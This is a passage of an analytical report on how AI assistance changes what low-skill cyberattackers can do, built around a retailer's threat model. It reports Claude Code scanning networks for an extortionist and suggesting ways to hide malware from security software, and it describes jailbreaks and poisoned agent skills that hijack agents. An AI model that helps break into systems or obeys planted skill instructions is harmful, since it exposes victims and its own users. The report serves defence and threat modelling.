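The better-known extortion campaign in the same report fits the low-skill profile less well. One criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent scanned thousands of VPN access points, helped break into networks and copied sensitive data, which the criminal then threatened to publish. Ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic calls the criminal sophisticated, and the criminal had given the agent a file of preferred methods, which a novice would not have had.

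The case bears on whether novices give up when defenses block them. When security software caught the criminal's first disguised programs, Claude Code suggested other ways to hide them. The FortiGate attacker also had AI assistance but could not get past many obstacles. The difference may be due to the criminal's greater skill, or to the agent's ability to run commands and see the results. The two reports don't include enough evidence to tell which. If the agent's ability explains it, novices with capable agents will give up less easily than the FortiGate attacker did.

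### Abilities and limits

The table compares the four low-skill or borderline cases, leaving out the extortion campaign.

| | FortiGate attacker | Pro-Russia hacktivists | GREYVIBE | UK ransomware seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs standard tools | Yes: scanners and common intrusion programs | Yes: scanners, password guessers and remote-desktop viewers | Yes, alongside its own malware | Not reported: sold tools to others |
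| Makes new tools | Yes with AI, but they fail in unusual conditions | Not reported for the control-system intrusions | Yes with AI, with serious design flaws | Yes, apparently only with AI |
| Debugs and adapts | Rarely succeeds, even with AI | Little sign of it | Yes: repeatedly changed its malware and delivery methods | Apparently not without AI |
| Persists with one victim | No: moves to easier targets | No: records the screen, changes settings and leaves | Yes | No break-ins reported |
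| Hides | Poorly: left plans and victims' data on an open server | Uses rented servers for cover, then publicises the attack | Poorly: left a username and test files | Fairly well on forums, but not from the AI provider |
| Most serious reported harm | Theft of organisations' complete credential databases | Physical damage and loss of remote control | Spying on soldiers | Unknown |

The safest assumption to take from this table is that low-skill attackers can run standard tools. The assumption that they can't debug is less certain, because GREYVIBE did adapt. In March 2026 it used AI to rewrite one of its remote-control programs. Hassan Nejad thinks the changes were mostly cosmetic, meant to evade the signatures that security software used to detect the old version.

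An attacker's persistence seems to depend on motive as much as on skill. The FortiGate attacker wanted money and could get it from anyone, so he or she had no reason to spend a week on a difficult victim. GREYVIBE wanted information from particular people, which easier victims would not have had. An amateur with a grudge against the retailer might behave more like GREYVIBE.

### The attackers who were not caught

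The claim that these attackers hide poorly is the least reliable part of the profile, because poor hiding is how investigators found much of their evidence. AWS could read the FortiGate attacker's plans because the attacker had left them unencrypted on a public server. WithSecure could watch GREYVIBE because of faults in the group's malware. The hacktivists published recordings of themselves. The ransomware seller used Anthropic's model, so Anthropic could examine the account. It would have had nothing to examine if the seller had run an open-weight model on their own computer.

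If careless attackers are more likely to be exposed, they will be overrepresented in published cases. Suppose one low-skill attacker in five is careless, and investigators are ten times as likely to expose a careless attacker as a careful one. About 71% of the attackers in published cases would then be careless.

Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. This sample is far larger than four, but it includes only people whom the company's automated safeguards or investigators caught. A fairer sample would record everyone who attacked a given set of machines, even those nobody could identify.

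The attackers' other weaknesses may look worse than they are for the same reason. People who leave their notes on an open server are probably worse than average at other technical tasks. A careful novice who logs in with a guessed password, takes what is there and leaves may never appear in a report, and the victim may never notice.

Published cases are also skewed toward successful attacks, because a security company has little reason to write a long report about someone who attacked thousands of systems and got into none. The cases therefore probably overstate how much harm a typical low-skill attacker does, even if they understate how well such attackers hide. They can show that serious harm is possible, but not how often it happens.

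By guessing passwords, the FortiGate attacker obtained a file that led to all of an organisation's accounts, and the hacktivists gained control of physical equipment. In both campaigns, the damage depended more on what the login protected than on the attacker's skill. The retailer's server has a similar weakness because it holds the keys to the mail and payment systems.

### Revising the retailer's attacker

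The retailer's first threat model allowed the attacker a few days, which now looks too short. The FortiGate campaign lasted more than five weeks, closer to the time RAND allows for OC2, although this attacker was less skilled than OC2 assumes. Even working around the clock, the attacker would have had only about an hour and a half for each of the 600 devices. The model should therefore have separate time budgets of several weeks for the whole campaign and an hour or two for this retailer.

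The retailer's threat model should now include an attacker who can get custom scripts from an AI model. The retailer can still assume that a stranger who wants money will give up when their tools fail, as long as other shops are easier to attack, but should not assume this of someone with a personal reason to attack this shop. The retailer should also assume that the attacker can hide, because investigators are lucky when an attacker leaves plans on a public server, and they often find those plans too late to help the victim.

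## How much AI assistance adds to a novice's abilities

In the retailer's threat model, a stranger with AI-written scripts gives up when the scripts fail. How long that assumption holds depends on how much AI adds to a novice's abilities, which case studies can't measure.

### Four kinds of uplift

Murray and colleagues' "volume uplift" covers both extra attackers and extra attempts, but these are worth separating because the evidence for each comes from different sources. That makes four kinds of uplift: more attackers, more attempts, higher success rates, and the ability to attack harder targets.

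AI can increase the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the share of attempts that succeed, and these effects multiply. If 1,000 attackers make 50 attempts each and 1% succeed, the result is 500 break-ins. If AI raises all three figures by a fifth, the result is 864, an increase of 73%, although each change alone might look minor in a study. A method that never works against a fully patched server will fail however many people try it, so the owner of such a server should worry mainly about AI that raises the chance of success above zero.

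### Trials with novices

The best evidence on success rates comes from a randomised trial that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from RAND. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and included three attack chains, each covering an operation from start to finish.

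Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

These results don't show that AI had no effect. Suppose half of the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and that 20% finished without AI and 38% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +38 percentage points, so the result would be consistent both with AI having no effect and with AI nearly tripling a novice's chance of finishing.

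The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift: AI gave people some basic skills, or enough motivation to carry on, but didn't help equally at every later step. This probably increases the number of attackers more than their success rate, because people who would have quit at the first obstacle keep trying, even if most of their attempts fail.

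Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't significant either, but they may understate the gain, because AI probably helped some weaker novices to finish, and they would have been slower than the few who could finish unaided.

The models' safeguards also slowed some participants. Half of those with AI met refusals, and 40% of that half, or about one AI user in five, needed three or more follow-up requests. An attacker using an open-weight model without safeguards might have done somewhat better.

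An older experiment, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), was also inconclusive. Participants attempted one attack challenge with only the open internet for help, then a different one with a language model. Their progress through the attack phases did not differ significantly between the rounds (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts), and no novice completed all four phases within the hour. Because the round with AI always came second, practice could have influenced the results, as could differences between the challenges.

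Data from a hacking competition seems to contradict RAND on who benefits from AI assistance. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, describes how the company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over three days and 36 challenges. Elite teams' output rose by a factor of up to 4.1, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. Hack The Box reports that, among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73.3% of those with AI completed one, compared with 46% of those without. The comparison was not randomized, so the AI teams may already have been more motivated or better prepared.

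Both findings could be right if the difficulty of the task determines who gains most. If AI tripled everyone's odds of success, a person with a 2% chance would rise to about 6%, a person with a 40% chance to 67%, and a person with a 95% chance to 98%. People who found the task moderately hard would gain the most. RAND's easiest chain may have been moderately hard for novices, whereas Hack The Box designed its challenges for experts. An uplift figure is therefore hard to use unless you know how difficult the task was, so the retailer should look for tests that resemble a break-in at a small shop.

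*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) found that an AI agent made it easier for a novice to get started in hacking competitions. This fits RAND's onboarding result, but it is weak evidence of uplift because learners also improve with practice. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) tested 34 people on recognising phishing emails and 24 others on detecting intrusions. With AI help, participants raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. Recognising an attack is a different skill from carrying one out, but the retailer's untrained staff could presumably benefit from AI too.

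### From chatbots to agents

RAND's participants used AI as a chatbot, so they had to carry out its advice themselves. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to the agent Claude Code. With the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only minimally, to get around hung processes. RAND's participants had eight hours and almost never solved the harder challenges.

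The test involved only models, not novices. RAND's researchers set up the agent, knew that every challenge had a solution, and could recognise when a run had stalled. A novice on the real internet would also have to choose a target and decide when to give up on it. One model also used progress that another model had already made on the same system, so at least one run was easier than a fresh attempt.

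The target systems also had nobody watching for the agent, blocking its connection or changing passwords while it worked. The FortiGate attacker often failed against better-defended systems, even with AI help.

Sperisen and colleagues still think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That seems right for a server that nobody patches or watches. A novice used to need someone else's code to attack even a known vulnerability, but an agent can now write and run that code. The retest is much less informative about a server that is kept patched and has someone reading its alerts.

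RAND's trial and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* both used models from 2025 or earlier, so neither can show how much a 2026 agent adds to what a real novice can achieve.

### What attackers asked Claude to do

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied people who chose to attack systems, unlike trial participants, who do so because researchers ask them to. They summarised the activity on each of the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse over one year, identified the techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, which gave them 13,873 observations.

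Most of these people used AI to prepare for attacks. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, 560 of them (67.3%) used AI to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others on the same network). AI may have been less useful for lateral movement because the attacker has to react to whatever the network contains, or few of these attackers may have got that far.

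The percentages measure demand for help rather than uplift, because a programmer who could have written the malware in a day counts the same as a novice who could never have written it alone.

Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added these parts because they wanted to identify accounts that deserved attention even if one part was missing or unclear. Traditional risk formulas instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any part makes the total zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack needs all three.

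On a simplified scale with up to 10 points for each of Anthropic's three parts, someone who builds working malware but has no known victim might score 7 for threat, 8 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying these scores gives 0, while adding them gives 15 out of 30. The sum would help a company decide whom to investigate, but 15 out of 30 doesn't mean a 50% chance of a successful attack. Guru and colleagues say that their scores don't predict success.

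The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but it would have had to improve a lot to explain the whole rise. If 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk attackers were active in each half-year, and Anthropic caught 20% of each group in the first half, a third of the caught accounts would be higher-risk. To reach 56% in the second half with the same population, Anthropic would have to catch 51% of the higher-risk group while still catching 20% of the low-risk group. Such an improvement is possible if investigators are looking specifically for dangerous accounts.

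Selection may also matter, because the study included only accounts with enough detail to map, and someone who spends days inside a victim's network leaves more detail than someone who asks for one script. The scoring is partly circular, since activities such as lateral movement and stealing stored passwords carry the most weight. If more attackers ask for help with these, their scores go up whether or not the help works. Anthropic both devised the score and applied it to its own users, so an outsider's rating of the same accounts would be useful.

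Guru and colleagues found only a weak correlation between skill and risk, which is the result most relevant to novices. When they took technical sophistication out of the risk score, it correlated with the remaining score at only r = 0.28. In a simple linear model, differences in skill would therefore account for only about 8% of the variation in that score (r² ≈ 0.08). The least-skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average, not many fewer than the 20 or so used by the most skilled.

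The study doesn't show that AI has made skill unimportant, because it has no comparable group of attackers without AI. Selection could also weaken the correlation between skill and danger, because people who are neither skilled nor dangerous are less likely to come to an investigator's attention. The retailer can reasonably conclude that a clumsy attacker may still be dangerous, but it's unclear how much of the danger comes from AI.

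### What criminals tell each other

If AI were turning large numbers of novices into capable attackers, some of them would probably talk about it. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched underground forums for discussions of AI. Their main sample contained 97,895 threads from November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, to December 2025. They used software to group the threads by topic and analysed about 3,200 of them closely.

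Many forum members asked for free access to "dark AI" services, which sellers advertised as chatbots without safeguards, but the researchers found no significant evidence that novices had used one to build a working tool. People claiming to be the developers of one well-known service admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Experienced programmers got more out of ordinary coding assistants, which they used mostly to write ordinary code. Several pointed out that users need to know enough to notice a mistake and ask for the right correction.

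Part of the explanation is that published code and criminal services had removed much of the skill barrier before chatbots arrived, so AI had less left to remove. A novice who can download a tested password-guessing program gains little from a model that writes another one. This argument is convincing for standard methods but weaker when the standard script fails on the target system.

AI was more useful to criminals who already depended on volume, such as those running spam websites, social-media bots and romance scams. It increased the number of attempts they could make more than it improved their skill. But forum members complained that competitors were flooding the same markets and that potential victims were becoming warier. Doubling the number of attempts may therefore produce less than twice as many successes.

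Hughes and colleagues also found that safeguards made misuse harder. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks for commercial models were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. Some switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the developer can't update the user's copy, but those models were slower and less capable.

The researchers later extended the sample to July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them closely. They found that criminals had widely adopted Claude for coding since January, mostly for the generic parts of illegal businesses. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful without expertise. The researchers also found strong demand for agent skills, the kind of add-on the retailer has installed in its assistant. In the main sample, they found no real discussion of disrupting companies'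 chatbots beyond news stories. That's mildly reassuring for the retailer, but the sample may miss customers who talk the assistant into a refund, since they may never visit a criminal forum.

The study covers only open forums, so it misses private groups, and people with a profitable method have a reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods normally create a market in tools and guides, which they would have expected to see. This was a good reply when novices depended on other people for help, but it may be weaker for 2026, because a novice whose agent fixes its own errors has less need to buy a guide or ask a question. But the researchers also found that newcomers valued the company on the forums as much as the knowledge, so some would probably still post.

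### Old attacks on a larger scale

The NCSC also thinks AI has changed the scale of attacks more than the methods. At the launch of its annual report on 3 November 2026, its chief, Richard Horne, said the threat was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. He blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a much larger scale. The law firm Mishcon de Reya attributes a similar view to the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. This adds little independent evidence, because the NCSC is part of one of the five governments.

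Novices have always relied on old kinds of attack, so the absence of new ones gives defenders little reassurance. If AI let ten times as many people exploit a year-old flaw, the owner of an unpatched server would be much worse off.

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* covers the period to 2028. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agency thinks it "highly likely" that financially motivated hackers will use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports and hospitals by then. The agency also expects states such as Russia and China to use AI routinely. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, efficiency and scale of attacks, but unlikely to change attackers' basic goals.

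These projections are mostly about whether attackers will use AI. They would come true even if a ransomware group added a minor AI feature to a program that already worked, so they don't help much with estimating uplift.

In January 2024, the NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years, and said that AI lowered the barrier for novice criminals and hacktivists. Two years later, Hughes and colleagues had found growth in automated scams but little sign of a lower barrier to hacking. RAND's retest followed within months, so the NCSC may have been right about novices but too early.

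### Why the answer expires

All of these estimates depend on which models people were using, and the models are improving quickly. AISI measures the length of cyber task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done significantly better than the February trend.

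Developers can limit access to their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and block dangerous requests. These measures stop helping once someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

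AISI estimated the lag by matching each open-weight model to the earlier closed model with the closest results. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. AISI thinks the attack would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI tested only two open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

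Opus 4.6 was one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges, so by June 2026 a similar ability was probably available without a developer's safeguards, at least for short tasks. A full-length run on the simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, well within the OC1 budget of $1,000. Forum users who in 2025 dismissed open-weight models as too weak might judge them differently now.

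In a July note on cybersecurity and frontier AI, ENISA (2026) expected open-weight models to reach a level similar to the frontier within 9 to 12 months. This doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's figure, because AISI measured how far behind existing open-weight models were, while ENISA forecast when they would catch up with the latest frontier models. AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match them.

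If the four-to-seven-month lag holds for those two models, open-weight equivalents would arrive between August and November 2026. ENISA's range, counted from its July note, gives April to July 2027. The retailer should prepare for the earlier dates, because patching a server a few months too soon has little downside.

### Setting and dating the skill assumption

The retailer should list what the attacker can do unaided separately from what AI can do for them. The unaided list can stay as it is. For the AI list, the retailer should assume the attacker can do anything the best open-weight model has done as an agent in tests where the prompts contained no security knowledge. It should add anything that publicly available commercial models have done under the same conditions, because some attackers will get past their safeguards.

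The assumption should have the same date as the tests, even if the retailer writes it down later. It should expire four months after that date, the short end of AISI's range. If only a restricted model has an ability, the retailer can leave that ability out for the first four months after the model appears. After that, the retailer should check the latest tests of open-weight models before leaving the ability out again.

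The table applies this rule to the evidence up to July 2026.

| Ability with AI assistance | Assume a low-skill attacker has it? | Basis | Reason to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce convincing messages in bulk | Yes | Hughes and colleagues found AI in use for bots and romance scams | Unlikely to need revision |
| Exploit a known flaw on an unpatched server that nobody watches | Yes | Sperisen and colleagues' agent solved comparable challenges in under an hour | A trial in which novices with current agents usually fail |
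| Fix a script that fails on such a server | Yes | The same agent needed almost no human help | The same kind of trial |
| Spread through a network while defenders respond | No | AISI and RAND tested only passive systems | Success against active defenders in tests |
| Find and exploit new flaws in up-to-date software | Not on this evidence | Guru and colleagues credit Mythos Preview with near-expert ability, but AISI had not found an open-weight equal | Check new tests from August 2026 |

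The retailer also needs to change its assumption about how long attackers persist. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer because they have AI. An hour or two is still a reasonable limit on the attention an attacker will give this one shop, but an agent can keep working after its user loses interest. The agent is limited by the cost of running it, which the retailer should record as a separate budget. Since AISI's tests date from July 2026, the whole assumption is due for review in November 2026.

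## Listing the parts of an AI system that can be attacked in bulk

In a deployed AI system, most of the targets that an outside attacker with AI-written scripts can find in bulk are the software and accounts around the model: the server that runs it, the frameworks that connect it to other programs, the keys, the add-ons and the logins. Jailbreaks and prompt injection go through the model's inputs and need separate tests.

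Attackers usually find these parts by searching. Public services such as Shodan and Censys scan the internet and keep a searchable list of which machines respond and what software they run. With agent skills and software packages, the attacker instead publishes one and waits for victims to install it.

### Model servers left open to the internet

A model server is a program that loads a model and answers requests from other programs. Ollama is a free model server for people who run open-weight models on their own hardware. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. An owner whose website runs on another machine can change one setting so that Ollama accepts the website's requests, but this can also allow requests from anyone else.

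SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026), a study done with Censys, counted 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. Far fewer were open at any one time. The scans produced 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day, so they found at most that many different servers on an average day. They found 36% of the servers only once. About 23,000 appeared repeatedly, and these matter most to an attacker who wants a server that stays online.

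Over 48% of the machines reported supporting tool calling, which lets a model use other programs, for example to run code or look up a file. SentinelLABS considers open servers with tools the most severe risk in the data. But a server can support tool calling without having any tools connected, so the share that would let a stranger run code is probably well below 48%.

Using an open server takes almost no skill, because it answers any correctly formatted request without the attacker having to guess a password or exploit a flaw. The attacker gets free computing while the owner pays for the electricity or the rental. The design fault is that a single network setting is the only barrier, with no login to keep attackers out once the owner changes it.

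Criminals have made a business of this. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) report on decoy servers that their employer, a company that sells protection for AI systems, put on the internet. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, about 972 a day. In one operation, bots searched for open servers. Other machines then tested those servers, on average two to eight hours after public scanning activity, to see which models they offered and how good the answers were. A website sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40–60% below the normal price.

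The 35,000 sessions came from several attackers and are not a count of victims. Still, they suggest that an owner who exposes a server by mistake may have only hours to notice. Cohen and Fogel call the activity systematic targeting, but they also say the attackers look for the easiest servers and can be deterred by small obstacles, which is typical of a mass-distributed attack. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* relays a larger figure from a press report. At least some of those attempts only checked which models a server offered, so the two totals aren't comparable.

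By late January, 60% of the traffic to the decoys came from a separate operation looking for servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. An open MCP server can be much more dangerous than an open model server, because a stranger may be able to use its tools directly. Depending on what the owner has connected, those tools could read files, query a database or run commands.

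The retailer should therefore check whether a stranger can reach the model on its rented server, and whether they can reach the interface through which the assistant issues refunds. A stranger who can reach only the model can use it to generate text for free and slow down the shop's assistant. A stranger who can reach the refund interface can issue refunds directly, without having to persuade the model.

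### AI frameworks with known vulnerabilities

A framework is ready-made software for building an AI application. It may store the assistant's instructions, pass messages to the model or run the tools the model calls. It needs broad access to do this, so a flaw in the framework can give an attacker the same access. When a vulnerable framework runs on an internet-facing server, the scanning services can help an attacker find it. If an exploit is public, breaking in then takes little skill.

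A programmer's own computer doesn't normally respond to scans, but attackers can reach the AI tools on it by publishing something for programmers to open. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews two such vulnerabilities in Claude Code that the security company Check Point disclosed in February 2026. Both depend on a programmer downloading a malicious repository, a folder of someone else's code and settings.

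One vulnerability, rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity, let settings in the repository run commands on the computer as soon as the agent started, before the programmer could say whether they trusted the folder. The other, rated 5.3, let the settings redirect all the agent's traffic to the attacker, including the token that proves the programmer's identity to the model provider. The lower-rated flaw might appeal more to a novice, because a working token is easy to use or sell, while exploiting an unfamiliar computer takes some knowledge.

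Anthropic fixed the flaws with versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65, and Li and colleagues report no victims, so the case is better evidence of the design fault than of how often attackers exploit it. Claude Code acted on settings that came with a stranger's files before anyone had approved them, and other agents that keep their settings in ordinary files could make the same mistake. Older versions remain vulnerable, although the update is free.

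Popular software gives a single exploit more targets. SentinelLABS found the same compressed model format on about 84,000 open Ollama machines, 48% of the total. It warned that one flaw in how software handles that format could affect a large part of them at once, but did not report such a flaw. A flaw in Ollama itself could be worse, since all the machines counted ran it, though not necessarily the same version.

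### Stolen keys and resold model access

A company that uses a commercial model usually pays by usage, and anyone who has its API key can use the model at the company's expense. Programmers sometimes publish keys by accident, for instance in code they share online, and an attacker can collect them with an automated search.

Microsoft has sued one group of alleged resellers. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of a network it calls Storm-2139 collected exposed customer credentials from public sources, used them to access AI service accounts, and resold the access with instructions for making harmful images. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants made thousands of such images through Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. These are allegations, not court findings,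 although the court had already granted an injunction that let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation.

It's less clear how the network got all of its keys. TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content* quotes the original complaint from December 2024, in which Microsoft said the precise method was unknown but the defendants seemed to have stolen keys systematically from several customers. Microsoft's February 2025 post names public sources for the keys but doesn't explain how investigators established this. Accidental publication probably accounts for some of the keys, but perhaps not all.

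The network divided the work so that its customers had very little to do. "Creators" wrote the tools, "providers" adapted and supplied them, and "users" made the images. One important tool was a relay that added a stolen key to a user's request and passed the request on to the AI company, so the user didn't need a key. The complaint lists public pages that held the relay's code and alleges that one defendant had a version adapted to Google's service.

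The customers who used the tools only had to follow instructions. Microsoft repeatedly calls the defendants sophisticated in its complaint, which may be true of the people who built the tools. Three of the seven alleged users apparently made no forbidden images, so they may only have wanted access to the model without paying full price.

The design fault is that a key alone grants access. A person who logs in can confirm a code on their phone, but when a program sends requests overnight, nobody is there to confirm one. The owner may not notice the misuse until the bill arrives. At the discounts that Cohen and Fogel saw, a buyer would pay €40 to €60 for usage that costs the owner €100.

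The retailer runs its own model and has no key of this kind to lose, but it does have a payment key. The €50 limit on refunds applies only to the assistant, so someone who steals the payment key might be able to issue much larger refunds, depending on what the payment company allows that key to do.

### Software packages and agent skills

Programmers routinely download packages of code from public repositories such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Agent skills are similar packages for AI agents. Each contains instructions in ordinary language, which the agent reads when it judges that they fit the task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and marketplaces soon held hundreds of thousands of skills. Li and colleagues note that the major marketplaces don't require a security review before publication.

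ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own machines. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Koi checked 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. Of these, 335 listed a fake prerequisite that was actually Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs. Atomic Stealer would probably not run on the retailer's rented server, but it might run on the laptop of an employee trying out a skill.

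Another security team extended the analysis and by 5 February 2026 had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. ClawHub accepted skills from any account more than a week old, so each extra skill took the attacker almost no effort. The attackers chose names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts. One malicious skill reached the top of its category before anyone noticed.

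An attacker can corrupt a skill at several points. Li and colleagues divide a skill's life into four stages: creation, distribution, deployment and execution. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) uses six, because it treats the agent's search for a skill, its choice among the results and later updates as separate opportunities for attack. The table combines the two schemes.

| Stage | What an attacker can do | Assumption that fails |
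|---|---|---|
| Writing | Hide hostile instructions behind a harmless description | The description matches the contents |
| Publication and storage | Imitate a popular name, take over an author's account, or put back an old version with a known flaw | The repository holds what a trustworthy author published |
| Search and selection | Fill the description with keywords, publish many near-copies, or fake ratings and certificates | A highly ranked skill is a good one |
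| Installation | Obtain one approval that covers everything the skill does later | The owner knows what they have approved |
| Use | Run a hidden script, or fetch instructions from a web page the attacker controls | The skill does only its advertised job |
| Update | Add hostile instructions to a skill that people trust | An approved skill stays as it was |

The owner grants the most permissions at the installation stage. Li and colleagues write A for the set of all actions open to the agent and D for the actions that the skill declares. By default, the owner approves A while thinking they are approving D, and the approval lasts through later sessions and versions. If the retailer's skill is meant to look up the location of parcels, D is that one task, while A includes reading customers' emails, sending replies, issuing refunds and possibly running code on the server. A skill's author can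 state a narrower list of tools, but the standard doesn't require any program to enforce it. Claude Code applies the list, but a related Anthropic toolkit for building agents does not.

The model can't be relied on to detect a malicious skill, because when a skill includes a script, the agent runs the script and receives only its output. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated this with a skill presented as a tool for making animated GIFs. The skill returned normal output to the agent while its script downloaded ransomware and encrypted the user's files.

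OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins, offered from 2023 to 2024, were safer in most of these respects. OpenAI reviewed every plugin, the code ran on its maker's server, and a plugin could perform only its listed operations. Few developers made them, partly because doing so required programming. Anyone who can write instructions can make a skill, which is why there are many useful skills and why a bad one is easy to publish.

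Careful inspection before installation would have caught many of the ClawHub skills, but some attacks add the harmful instructions only after inspection. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a skill with harmless files that sent the agent to a documentation page they controlled. After the skill passed review, they changed the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. No scanner that checked the skill flagged it. The same group examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, relied on outside instructions that somebody could change in this way.

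Packages have a similar weakness. If a script requests a package without naming a version, the computer may fetch whatever version is current when the script runs. SafeDep, another security company, demonstrated in January 2026 that an attacker can publish a harmless script, wait for people to approve it, and then publish a malicious version of a package the script uses. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to write the script, because AI models that write skills occasionally refer to packages that don't exist, and an attacker who notices can register the name.

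A campaign in July 2026 combined a malicious skill with a malicious PyPI package and recorded more than 1.7 million installations. It collected cloud passwords and other credentials, mostly from programmers' machines. Li and colleagues classify it among the campaigns that manipulated rankings, so some of those installations may be fake. The websites that hosted the skill removed it within twelve hours of being told, but a skill is just a folder of files, and copies survived on other sites and on the machines of people who had installed it.

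Laboratory tests suggest that agents often follow a poisoned skill once they open it. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 879 attacks, built from 71 skills, on eight combinations of model and agent software. The highest success rate for any combination was 86.3% when the harm came during the same task. It was 69.3% when the skill appeared harmless on first use but quietly rewrote itself to do harm on a later use.

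Those rates probably overstate the danger of an average malicious skill. For attacks within a single task, Ning and colleagues used only files that agents had opened in at least 30% of normal runs, and they removed unworkable attacks. But many of the failures happened because the agent never opened the poisoned file, so they are not evidence that it would have resisted. The researchers also had an AI agent write the attacks, with no access to the victim's system after installation. An attacker who publishes skills to strangers would also lack that access, and could also use an AI agent to write the attacks.

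### Accounts with weak passwords

An AI product has administrators who can change its instructions and read its conversations, and it may also have customers who log in. An attacker can find the login pages through the same scanning services, or by trying the addresses that common products use. Getting in takes little skill if the password is a factory default or one the owner has used elsewhere. The FortiGate attacker got into firewalls by guessing passwords, and the same method would work on an AI product's administrator page if only a password protected it.

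Programs have weak passwords too. Programmers building an AI application often use a simple placeholder instead of a real key. Cohen and Fogel saw attackers try such placeholders against their decoys, much as Mirai tried a list of factory passwords. This works only if someone forgot to replace the placeholder before the application went live, but checking is still worthwhile for an attacker who tries thousands of servers.

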